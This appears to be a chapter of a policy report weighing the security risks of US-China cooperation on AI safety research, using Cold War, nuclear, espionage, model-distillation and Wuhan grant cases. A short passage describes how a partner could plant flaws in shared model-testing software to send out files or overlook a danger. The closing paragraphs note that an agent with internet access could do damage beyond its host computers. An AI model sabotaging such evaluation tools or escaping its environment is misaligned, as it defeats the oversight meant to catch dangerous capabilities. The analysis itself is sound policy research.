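The KGB also had specialists for this work, in a scientific branch called Directorate T with an operating arm called Line X. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) dates this structure to 1970. By 1985 Directorate T probably had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Line X officers often posed as science attachés or trade officials, and some joined academic exchanges. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad but seems to have used academic cover less.

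Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) recounts that Vetrov photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents, and that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. Until then, a few American officials had suspected the programme but could not document it. A later National Academies panel found the papers remarkable but warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors.

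### How much came through scientists

In May 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, estimated in Senate testimony that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily useful technology the Soviet Union had acquired from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications. He attributed only "a small percentage" to direct exchanges among scientists and students (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*).

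The Pentagon published more detailed figures in September 1985, in a study that the CIA had directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup --Weinberger* (1985). They cover the late 1970s and early 1980s and show which Soviet agencies had fulfilled the VPK's requests:

| Collecting agency | Share of all fulfilled requests | Share of the most significant |
|---|---|---|
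| KGB, GRU and East European services | 60–70% | about 90% |
| Academy of Sciences and two state committees | about 20% | about 5% |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | about 15% | about 9% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because several agencies sometimes worked on the same request. The table also shows who collected the technology but not how. A KGB officer who posed as a visiting academic counts in the first row, while the Academy of Sciences could fulfil a request without sending anyone to an American laboratory. The 5% is therefore only a rough guide to what leaked through exchanges.

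Particular Soviet gains also suggest that exchanges mattered less than spying. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists scientific conferences that Soviet officials considered especially useful. By Soviet estimates, the KGB and GRU saved their military researchers about 100 person-years of work through these conferences. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter probably saved more than 1,000 person-years and about five years of development time.

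Illegal trade may have done more damage than scientific exchanges, and limits on visiting professors would not have stopped it. Over about ten years, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, mostly through dummy companies and false export papers. The Pentagon thought this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6.

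The number of American universities that Soviet collectors targeted rose from about 20 to more than 60. The collectors mostly wanted applied technology and engineering, and the visitors' backgrounds roughly matched the VPK's needs. However, there was little evidence that particular scientists had orders to collect for military projects.

### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

The Reagan administration considered tighter controls on scientific communication, and the Corson panel examined whether they would do more good than harm. Intelligence agencies briefed the whole panel on secret material. Six members with higher clearances, including Deutch and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, received further briefings and wrote the memorandum on intelligence.

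The panel found that "very little" of the technology the Soviet Union had acquired came from universities and open scientific communication. Almost all the evidence of leakage from universities concerned visitors who had abused their status. Some had strayed from the agreed field of study or tried to evade travel restrictions, and one or two had taken part in clearly illegal intelligence work. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to an improvement in a particular Soviet weapon.

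Some of the suspicions also had weak grounds. Deutch and colleagues complain that intelligence officers treated long hours in the library as suspicious, a standard that would make most American researchers suspects. They also describe some academics as completely insensitive to national security.

The lack of proven damage is limited evidence that the exchanges were safe. To prove damage, an investigator would have to trace information from an American laboratory to the Soviet Union and then into a weapon. The government's technology-transfer committee had begun to study the problem only in late 1981 and was still mainly collecting incidents. Screening may also have kept losses low, in which case the record does not show what unscreened exchanges would have leaked. The 1985 figures broadly support the panel, although 20% of all fulfilled requests is more than "very little" suggests.

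The panel was more concerned about practical know-how, which a visitor could learn as a kind of apprentice during a long research stay. American intelligence agencies considered this a leading danger. Collins found the same problem with lasers, but here it was harder to manage because an intelligence service could choose the apprentice.

The National Academies recommended that universities remain free to do and discuss any research unless it involved a technology that met four conditions:

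1. The technology is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and its application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

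The government could classify research that met all four conditions and would soon lead to military products. For a small grey area in between, the panel suggested milder restrictions. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from a project it funded, or take 60 days to ask for changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel's example was university work on large-scale integrated circuits that was turning into manufacturing technology.

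Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985, three days after his defense secretary had presented the CIA-directed study. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if national security requires control. This policy is simpler than the panel's scheme because it has no grey area. But it makes an exception for restrictions in existing laws, including export laws, and the present exemption for fundamental research developed around that exception.

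### What the Americans learned

The exchanges also helped American intelligence. Deutch and colleagues say that American participants provided significant information on Soviet military technology. Visits showed Americans how Soviet institutions worked, and open contact gave them access to Soviet science in many important fields. By 1985 the Pentagon considered Soviet technology roughly equal to the West's, or slightly better, in some materials, explosives and sensors for weapons already in use.

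More information still flowed to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Deutch and colleagues thought this was to be expected when the stronger scientific country opens its laboratories to the weaker one. The flow was more even when both sides sent senior scientists, who had more to tell and knew what to ask. But Soviet agencies chose and briefed their visitors carefully, while American scientists often reported late on their trips or not at all. Some of the imbalance therefore came from poor American organisation, which Washington could have improved without cancelling any exchanges.

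### A joint nuclear test

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 brought weapons scientists together for a much narrower purpose. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty was still not in force in 1988, largely because the two countries disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion.

Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, which it considered more accurate, while Moscow preferred seismic measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Seismic instruments can measure an explosion from far away, but CORRTEX requires more access to the test site because it uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

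The two sides agreed to try the methods on one explosion in each country, both between 100 and 150 kilotons. They carried out the first in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first chance for scientists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories to meet and work together.

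American and Soviet scientists could work together without opening up a bomb. The monitoring cable measured a shock wave in rock, which let the visitors work out the explosion's power but told them little about the weapon's design. A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up its electrical signals, so the method was safe only if the hosts could block them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, the $25 million Nevada explosion was meant only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The hosts therefore did not have to expose an experiment they needed for their own weapons programme.

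The visitors saw parts of each other's test sites. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, and American military transport planes flew in across Soviet territory. Each government had accepted this exposure to get a reliable measurement. In his statement after the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive, though he was also trying to persuade Moscow to accept it for routine use. The treaty came into force in December 1990 with new verification rules.

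### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories began meeting their Chinese counterparts to discuss how to verify arms-control agreements and keep nuclear materials secure. These meetings are probably the closest precedent for joint AI safety research. They involved the same two countries and concerned safety, but many of the people who knew enough to discuss the subject also knew how to build the weapons.

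In June 1998, Congress set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate technology losses through Chinese launches of American satellites. The inquiry expanded to the weapons laboratories in October. The committee's public report, released in May 1999, accused China of stealing classified information on all the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The laboratory exchanges ended in the uproar that followed.

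Scholars at Stanford replied to the Cox committee in December with Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues' *The Cox Committee Report* (1999). In it, Alastair Iain Johnston criticises the committee's use of facts and evidence about Chinese policy, Panofsky disputes its allegations about nuclear theft, and Marco Di Capua covers the laboratory exchanges. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky also objects that the committee alleged extensive losses without weighing them against the benefits of scientific contact. Physics Today (1999) found that both the Cox report and the press tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

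The critics had their own connections to the subject. Panofsky had helped write the reassuring intelligence memorandum of 1982, and Di Capua worked at Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories. Cox's office published Nicholas Rostow's reply to Panofsky, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists alongside the Stanford assessment.

In April 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably accelerated its weapons programme. But they could not determine how much China had gained from spying, from contact with foreign scientists, from publications or from its own research. Theft from a laboratory is evidence against a scientific exchange only if the exchange made the theft possible.

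In at least one clear case, scientific contact led to a leak. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information to Chinese scientists during a visit to Beijing in 1985. He had described research that used lasers to simulate conditions in a nuclear explosion. The laboratory exchanges began after his visit, so cancelling them would not have prevented the leak.

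The committee's work on rockets may be more relevant to AI safety. Three Chinese rockets launching American satellites failed within 38 months. John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, rejected some of the early allegations, including a rumour that China had obtained American encryption technology from a crash. But in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he accepts that the accident investigations transferred technology to China and that the State Department had not licensed them. The investigations were a form of safety work, but explaining why one rocket failed can make the next one more reliable, and long-range missiles use much of the same technology.

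Lewis Franklin, another of the Stanford authors, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was* that the United States gained commercially from better Chinese rockets, which mostly carried American-built satellites. They put eight American satellites and one French one into orbit between 1990 and 1998, which helped American companies dominate the Asian market. This commercial gain does not answer the worry about missiles.

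### What carries over to AI

The Cold War record gives some reason to focus on long research stays and to doubt that restricting exchanges would stop most losses. It also suggests that the same visit can help both countries' intelligence services. These lessons seem likely to hold for AI because they depend mostly on how people learn from each other and how many other ways a determined government has to acquire technology.

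The small Soviet share is a less reliable guide to what China might gain. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet researchers were strong in basic and applied science but had trouble turning advanced devices into equipment that factories could mass-produce. China's leading AI developers have much less trouble with that step. An American who spent a month in one of their laboratories would probably learn more about building AI than most visitors to Soviet universities learned about building computers.

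Most VPK technology requests were for hardware. A visiting student could not take home a chip-making machine, but someone with access to a company's computers might be able to copy a model's parameters. For AI, the length of a visit may therefore matter less than what the visitor can access on the network. American universities also held much of the research that Soviet visitors wanted, whereas private companies now hold the most valuable knowledge about training frontier models. The Corson panel's finding about universities therefore provides little evidence about the risks of a joint project inside one of those companies.

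*Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report, set out four conditions for restricting university research that are still useful. Methods for training frontier models meet the first two because they develop quickly and have both civilian and military uses. It is harder to say whether a particular method would meet the third by giving China a significant military advantage in the near term. Many methods would fail the fourth because Chinese developers have found them independently or anyone can read about them. By this standard, a government could reasonably restrict a few unpublished techniques but would have little reason to restrict most academic safety research.

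The 1988 nuclear test offers a more limited lesson for AI. A treaty specified the quantity the two sides needed to measure, and they could measure it with a cable outside the bomb. No single number shows how dangerous an AI system is. A team testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks would have to see many of its answers, and those could reveal much more about the model than the cable revealed about the bomb.

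## Intelligence gathering around AI research today

An intelligence service can learn from a joint AI project even if every scientist on it is honest. Scientists report on their trips to employers and sometimes to governments, and others may read those reports for their own purposes. The Soviet Union briefed its travelling scientists on what to look for, and either the United States or China could do the same today.

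### What a joint project offers an intelligence service

Researchers accidentally reveal a lot in technical conversations, and a trained questioner can draw out more. She may say something slightly wrong and wait for an expert to correct her, or ask five people one harmless question each and combine their answers. Nobody has to break a rule, and none of the five people has anything unusual to report.

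Collaborators also learn who knows what. A paper on a large model may have a hundred authors, but after a few months of video calls a partner will know which two people everyone turns to when a training run fails. An intelligence service could use those names to decide whose email to break into or whom to recruit. Collaborators also find out who is short of money, angry about a promotion or worried about parents in the other country.

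An intelligence recruiter's approach may look like ordinary academic contact. In 2017 a Chinese university invited an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to give a talk. There he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was using a false name. Xu later asked him for design information and a list of the files on his work computer. By then the company was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted Xu of economic espionage offences in 2021. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The case involved a lecture about aircraft rather than a joint AI project, but a recruiter could just as easily invite someone to talk about AI safety.

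Shared computing creates a different risk. A visiting researcher needs an account to run experiments. If the host has not separated the project's machines from the rest of its network, the visitor, or anyone who steals the visitor's password, may gain access to much more than the experiment, perhaps even a frontier model's parameters.

A partner could also plant a flaw in software that both sides use. Programs for testing models often run on the same machines as the model and have wide permissions. Someone who contributed code could make such a program send files out or overlook one danger. The second flaw might be harder to notice, because the program would otherwise work normally. A third party could also break into the partner's systems and alter the code there, so the partner might not be responsible for the flaw.

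### An engineer who copied Google's files

One of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding (not the scholar Jeffrey Ding) came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

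At the same time, he discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern scanned his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

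Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of such proof, as Reuters reports in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The jury had heard that the engineer applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help China catch up in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads covered by the charges, which probably made the application weaker evidence of his intent when he uploaded the files.

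On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced the engineer Linwei Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

It isn't clear that any Chinese company gained from the theft. The Google engineer's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors had to prove theft, but not that anyone built anything with the files.

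The State Department nevertheless sanctioned Zhisuan on 19 October, as well as the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research and investment, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

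None of this involved joint research. The engineer had access because Google employed him, and a ban on working with Chinese scientists would not have removed that access.

### Copying a model through its answers

The largest recent accusations concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this openly with their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models in this way. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, its family of models:

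| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies on political topics |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | coding agents, use of software tools |

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, using it as a reward model for DeepSeek's own training. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

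Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says people setting up such accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups. This is the closest connection between the copying and research cooperation, because a company that gives outside safety researchers easier access to its models may also give that access to people who falsely claim to be researchers.

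The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memo by President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who blamed "industrial-scale" campaigns by entities based mainly in China (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). The Chinese embassy replied that China's development came from its own effort and from mutually beneficial international cooperation.

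In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Bessent threatened sanctions. According to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*, Moonshot replied that its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both claims could be true, since a company can improve its design and also train on answers from a rival's model.

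In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, though that does not mean the government ordered it.

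China's commerce ministry responded the next day. In the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusation baseless, but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The spokesperson said American companies extensively distil Chinese models and accused Washington of a double standard.

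American companies may well do this, but the comparison is imperfect. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers have already given them away, while Anthropic says the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which it does not sell in China. The ministry considers the geographical restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair, but that does not settle whether the Chinese companies broke them.

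In July the ministry had made a more factual point, that the accusers ignored how close together American and Chinese frontier models had come out (Global Times, *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). A short gap does leave less time for copying, but if MiniMax could change targets within a day, a few weeks might be enough to collect useful answers.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the copying helped. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one Chinese laboratory. The millions of exchanges suggest that the accused companies found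 the answers useful, but don't show how much worse their models would have been without them.

### What the cases reveal about joint research

The Google engineer was an employee, and the companies accused of distillation posed as customers, so neither needed a joint project. Governments could better prevent similar losses by watching for unusual file transfers and suspicious accounts than by cancelling academic workshops.

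Few joint projects have given Chinese researchers access to an American frontier developer's systems, so there have been few opportunities for capabilities to leak through them. The scarcity of such cases therefore does not show that joint research is safe.

Some losses are also much easier to detect than others. An employee who copies files or a customer who sends millions of requests leaves records on the company's computers, but a visitor who remembers a remark does not. Suppose employees steal secrets ten times and visitors draw out secrets in conversation ten times. If investigators catch half of the employees but only one visitor in twenty, they will catch five employees on average, and there is about a 60% chance that they will catch no visitors. Conversation would then look harmless in the record even though it had caused as many losses as theft. Drawing out information may also not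 be a crime, in which case even a visitor whom everyone suspected would never appear in court records.

The people who get caught may also be unusually careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that the Google engineer acted much like others in similar cases but was more blatant, advertising Google's technology to investors in China. Even so, federal officers did not search the engineer's home until January 2024, more than 19 months after his first uploads. A more discreet employee might have gone unnoticed for longer.

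The public record can also exaggerate the danger. A count of cases made in February 2026 would have included an espionage conviction that prosecutors had announced but the judge later set aside. Because the record includes unproven accusations and omits some real cases, nobody knows whether the total is too high or too low.

A joint test that produced only ordinary answers would add very little to what a determined company can already get. If American and Chinese researchers jointly asked a model 20,000 questions, they would collect about 0.15% as many answers as Anthropic says MiniMax did. But testers sometimes receive more than customers do, such as a version without safeguards or a full record of the model's reasoning, and a small number of those answers could be worth more to a developer.

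### Insight as a reason to talk

Some Americans want talks with China partly because of what they might learn. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chu wanted to know about China's successes and failures in AI. Chu also warned that, without contact, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

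A Chinese security official could cite that remark as a reason to stay away. China's Ministry of State Security already warns people who study or work abroad that foreign services may try to recruit them. In August 2023 it announced two cases in which, it said, the CIA had recruited Chinese citizens it met while they were studying, one in Italy and the other in Japan. Outsiders cannot verify either account, but the method described is much like Xu's. Chinese scientists who hear such warnings have reason to say little at a meeting with Americans, especially if the Americans have said publicly that they come to collect information.

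Whether mutual insight is harmful or helpful depends partly on what each side learns. If Americans learn that a Chinese laboratory has a new model and how carefully the laboratory tested it, they can judge the danger better without being able to build the model. If they learn how the laboratory trained it, they gain capability, which is leakage from China's point of view. If they learn how to break into the laboratory's systems, the talks have made China less safe.

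Learning how far along a rival is can make a company more or less cautious, depending on what it believed before. Suppose an American company would cut its safety testing short if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that a Chinese rival had secretly caught up. If it puts the chance at 40%, it will cut the testing short, and talks that revealed the truth would lead it to test in full in the 60% of cases where the rival was still behind. If it puts the chance at 10%, it will test in full anyway, and learning the truth would make it cut the testing short one time in ten. Knowledge of a rival's progress therefore seems most useful when fear of secret progress is already making companies hurry, and it could do harm when they are calm.

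The same reasoning applies to a Chinese company, except that Americans can download and study most Chinese models, while the leading American developers don't release their parameters. The Chinese would therefore probably learn more than the Americans from a frank exchange about released models. Americans would gain mainly from hearing about unreleased work, which Chinese participants would have the most reason to hide.

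Each side can also mislead the other about its progress. A delegation might exaggerate to discourage a rival or understate to avoid new export controls, and the other side would have trouble detecting either. Working on the same experiment would make some false claims harder to maintain, because each team could see what the other's people and machines could do, but it would also give both intelligence services more to collect.

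Governments can avoid most of this risk by choosing subjects that reveal little about their models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two countries share their experience of AI's effects on society, such as its effects on youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But neither government would learn from such a conversation whether the other had made secret progress.

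## The Wuhan coronavirus grant as a warning for joint dual-use research

In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding research in China that aimed to prevent pandemics. It gave the money to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed part of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The research was dual-use, meaning that it could protect people or endanger them. Much AI safety research is also dual-use, and the grant shows how a joint project of this kind can go wrong even if nobody steals anything.

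### What the grant paid for

Animal coronaviruses had already caused two serious human diseases, SARS and MERS. EcoHealth proposed to study coronaviruses in Chinese bats and find out which might infect people next. The best public account of what followed is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. By 2020 NIH had awarded about $3.75 million under the grant. The Wuhan institute received $598,611, or about 16%, and Wuhan University's School of Public Health received $201,221.

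Collecting a virus from a bat does not reveal whether it could infect humans. To find out, the Wuhan researchers made chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses. According to an NIH letter to Congress quoted in The Washington Times (2022), they used mice to test whether spike proteins from wild bat coronaviruses could bind to ACE2, a receptor on human cells. The experiment could warn doctors about a dangerous wild virus, but it could also produce a virus more dangerous than the ones it started with.

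### A limit on virus growth

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. In October 2014, five months after the grant began, the American government paused new funding for some such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In May 2016 NIH staff read EcoHealth's latest progress report and asked whether the pause applied. EcoHealth replied that its chimeric viruses were very unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop work on any that grew faster than a set limit and to tell NIH immediately. NIH accepted, so the main safeguard on EcoHealth's work was one that EcoHealth had proposed.

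NIH reviewed the grant again in 2018 under new rules and again decided not to send it for higher-level review. But its award for the fifth year required EcoHealth to report immediately if a virus grew more than ten times (one log) better than the wild strain.

EcoHealth's report on that year was due at the end of September 2019. NIH's rules gave the agency 30 days to follow up on a late report, but it did not request this one until 23 July 2021, in a letter from NIH official Michael Lauer (Lauer, 2021). EcoHealth submitted the report on 3 August, nearly two years late. NIH then concluded that one of the Wuhan experiments had exceeded the limit.

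In November 2021, NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks and original electronic files behind the fourth- and fifth-year reports. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) lists an email that EcoHealth sent to the Wuhan institute ten days later. When the audit appeared in January 2023, the institute still had not supplied the records.

### The audit and EcoHealth's defence

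The auditors found fault with both American organisations. NIH had failed to follow up on the report and had not explained what "immediate notification" meant. It also terminated the grant improperly in April 2020, citing a reason the regulations did not allow and not telling EcoHealth how to appeal. It reversed the termination in July but suspended the grant. EcoHealth had filed its report late, failed to obtain the notebooks, and left its payments to partners out of a public database for at least five years. It had also charged $89,171 in improper costs.

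EcoHealth repaid the money but disputed some of the charges and pointed out that they came to only about 1% of its awards. Its more important objections were about the late report and the experiment.

EcoHealth said its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH's system locked them out because NIH had just renewed the grant. The auditors found that someone had started the report that month, but found no evidence that EcoHealth had finished uploading it or complained about being locked out.

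EcoHealth also said that NIH had misread the experiment. The researchers had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include copies from dead and incomplete viruses, rather than measuring the amount of infectious virus. The difference appeared early and had disappeared by the end. The experiment used few mice, and nobody repeated it. EcoHealth added that it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and that NIH had raised no concern when they discussed the report.

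The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate notification, but they did not judge the science. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment, and the notebooks might have shown whether they did. EcoHealth may therefore have lost its best evidence when the Wuhan lab stopped cooperating.

EcoHealth considered the demand for the notebooks unfair in any case. NIH had told it to stop paying Wuhan 18 months earlier, and political tension had since cut off communication between the scientists. The auditors acknowledged these difficulties but replied that federal rules still required EcoHealth to ensure access. Both points seem right, because EcoHealth had accepted a duty it could not perform without Wuhan's cooperation.

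### Suspension and debarment

HHS debarred the Wuhan institute on 19 September 2023 and suspended EcoHealth on 15 May 2024, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). Debarment excludes an organisation from federal grants and contracts for a set period. In its notice, HHS (2025) gave the legal ground against EcoHealth as a lack of "present responsibility", which roughly means that the government could not trust it with public money. EcoHealth contested the decision and proposed a settlement.

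On 17 January 2025 HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. EcoHealth had ended Daszak's employment on 6 January. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) credits the debarment to evidence from the committee's investigation.

### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. The text, White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), criticises the Biden administration for funding life-science research in China. It told officials to:

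- end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight
- end funding of other life-science research in those places if it could threaten public health or national security
- suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research elsewhere, at least until a new policy was ready
- make grant recipients certify that they take no part in such work abroad, with a ban on funding of up to five years for violations.

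The order gave officials 120 days to replace a 2024 policy on risky biological research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2024 policy was due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order, and that institutions had already prepared for it. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

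The new policy prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Less clear-cut cases can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body. Institutions must check all their life-science research. Agencies had up to 120 days to explain how the rules would work.

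The restrictions on cooperation with China go well beyond chimeric viruses. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and reports that it prohibits life-science research involving an "entity of concern". Purely computational research is allowed unless such an entity takes part. It could therefore be illegal for the US government to fund a project in which American and Chinese scientists used AI to study viruses, even if they did no lab work. The policy also sets up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

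### Where the question of the pandemic's origin stands

American intelligence agencies disagree about how COVID-19 began, and most of them have little confidence in their own answers. These are the positions they had made public by January 2025:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural contact with an infected animal | Low |
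| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |

The CIA was undecided until January 2025, and even then it said a natural origin was still plausible. Low confidence generally means that the evidence is thin, doubtful or hard to corroborate, so four views held with low or moderate confidence do not add up to a firm conclusion. In April 2025 the White House presented a laboratory leak as the true origin, with much more certainty than the agencies had expressed. A World Health Organization expert group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided.

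A laboratory leak would not necessarily implicate the American grant, since the Wuhan institute also did other research. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the disputed experiments were connected to the pandemic virus. As the funder, NIH had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and nobody could check it against the missing notebooks.

EcoHealth submitted its report late and NIH failed to ask for it, whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. A laboratory origin would make these oversight failures more alarming, but they would not be evidence that better paperwork would have prevented the pandemic.

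### Research meant to prevent harm can create it

The grant only partly supports this claim. NIH believed that an experiment meant to identify dangerous viruses had produced one that grew more than ten times better than expected, the kind of result the limit was meant to catch. But there is no public evidence that this virus infected anyone, and EcoHealth disputes that it grew meaningfully better. NIH also worried that without such research the world would be less prepared for the next pandemic.

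AI safety research resembles virology when researchers have to bring out a dangerous ability to measure it. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, as in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen raise a similar concern.

Much other safety research, such as looking for signs of deception inside an existing open-weight model, creates no new dangerous object, although its findings may still have harmful uses. AI researchers can also often work on a small model that could do little damage if it escaped. A frontier model needs expensive computers to run, whereas a virus can spread from one infected person without anyone's help. However, people can copy a stolen model perfectly and indefinitely, and an agent with internet access can do damage without leaving the computers it started on.

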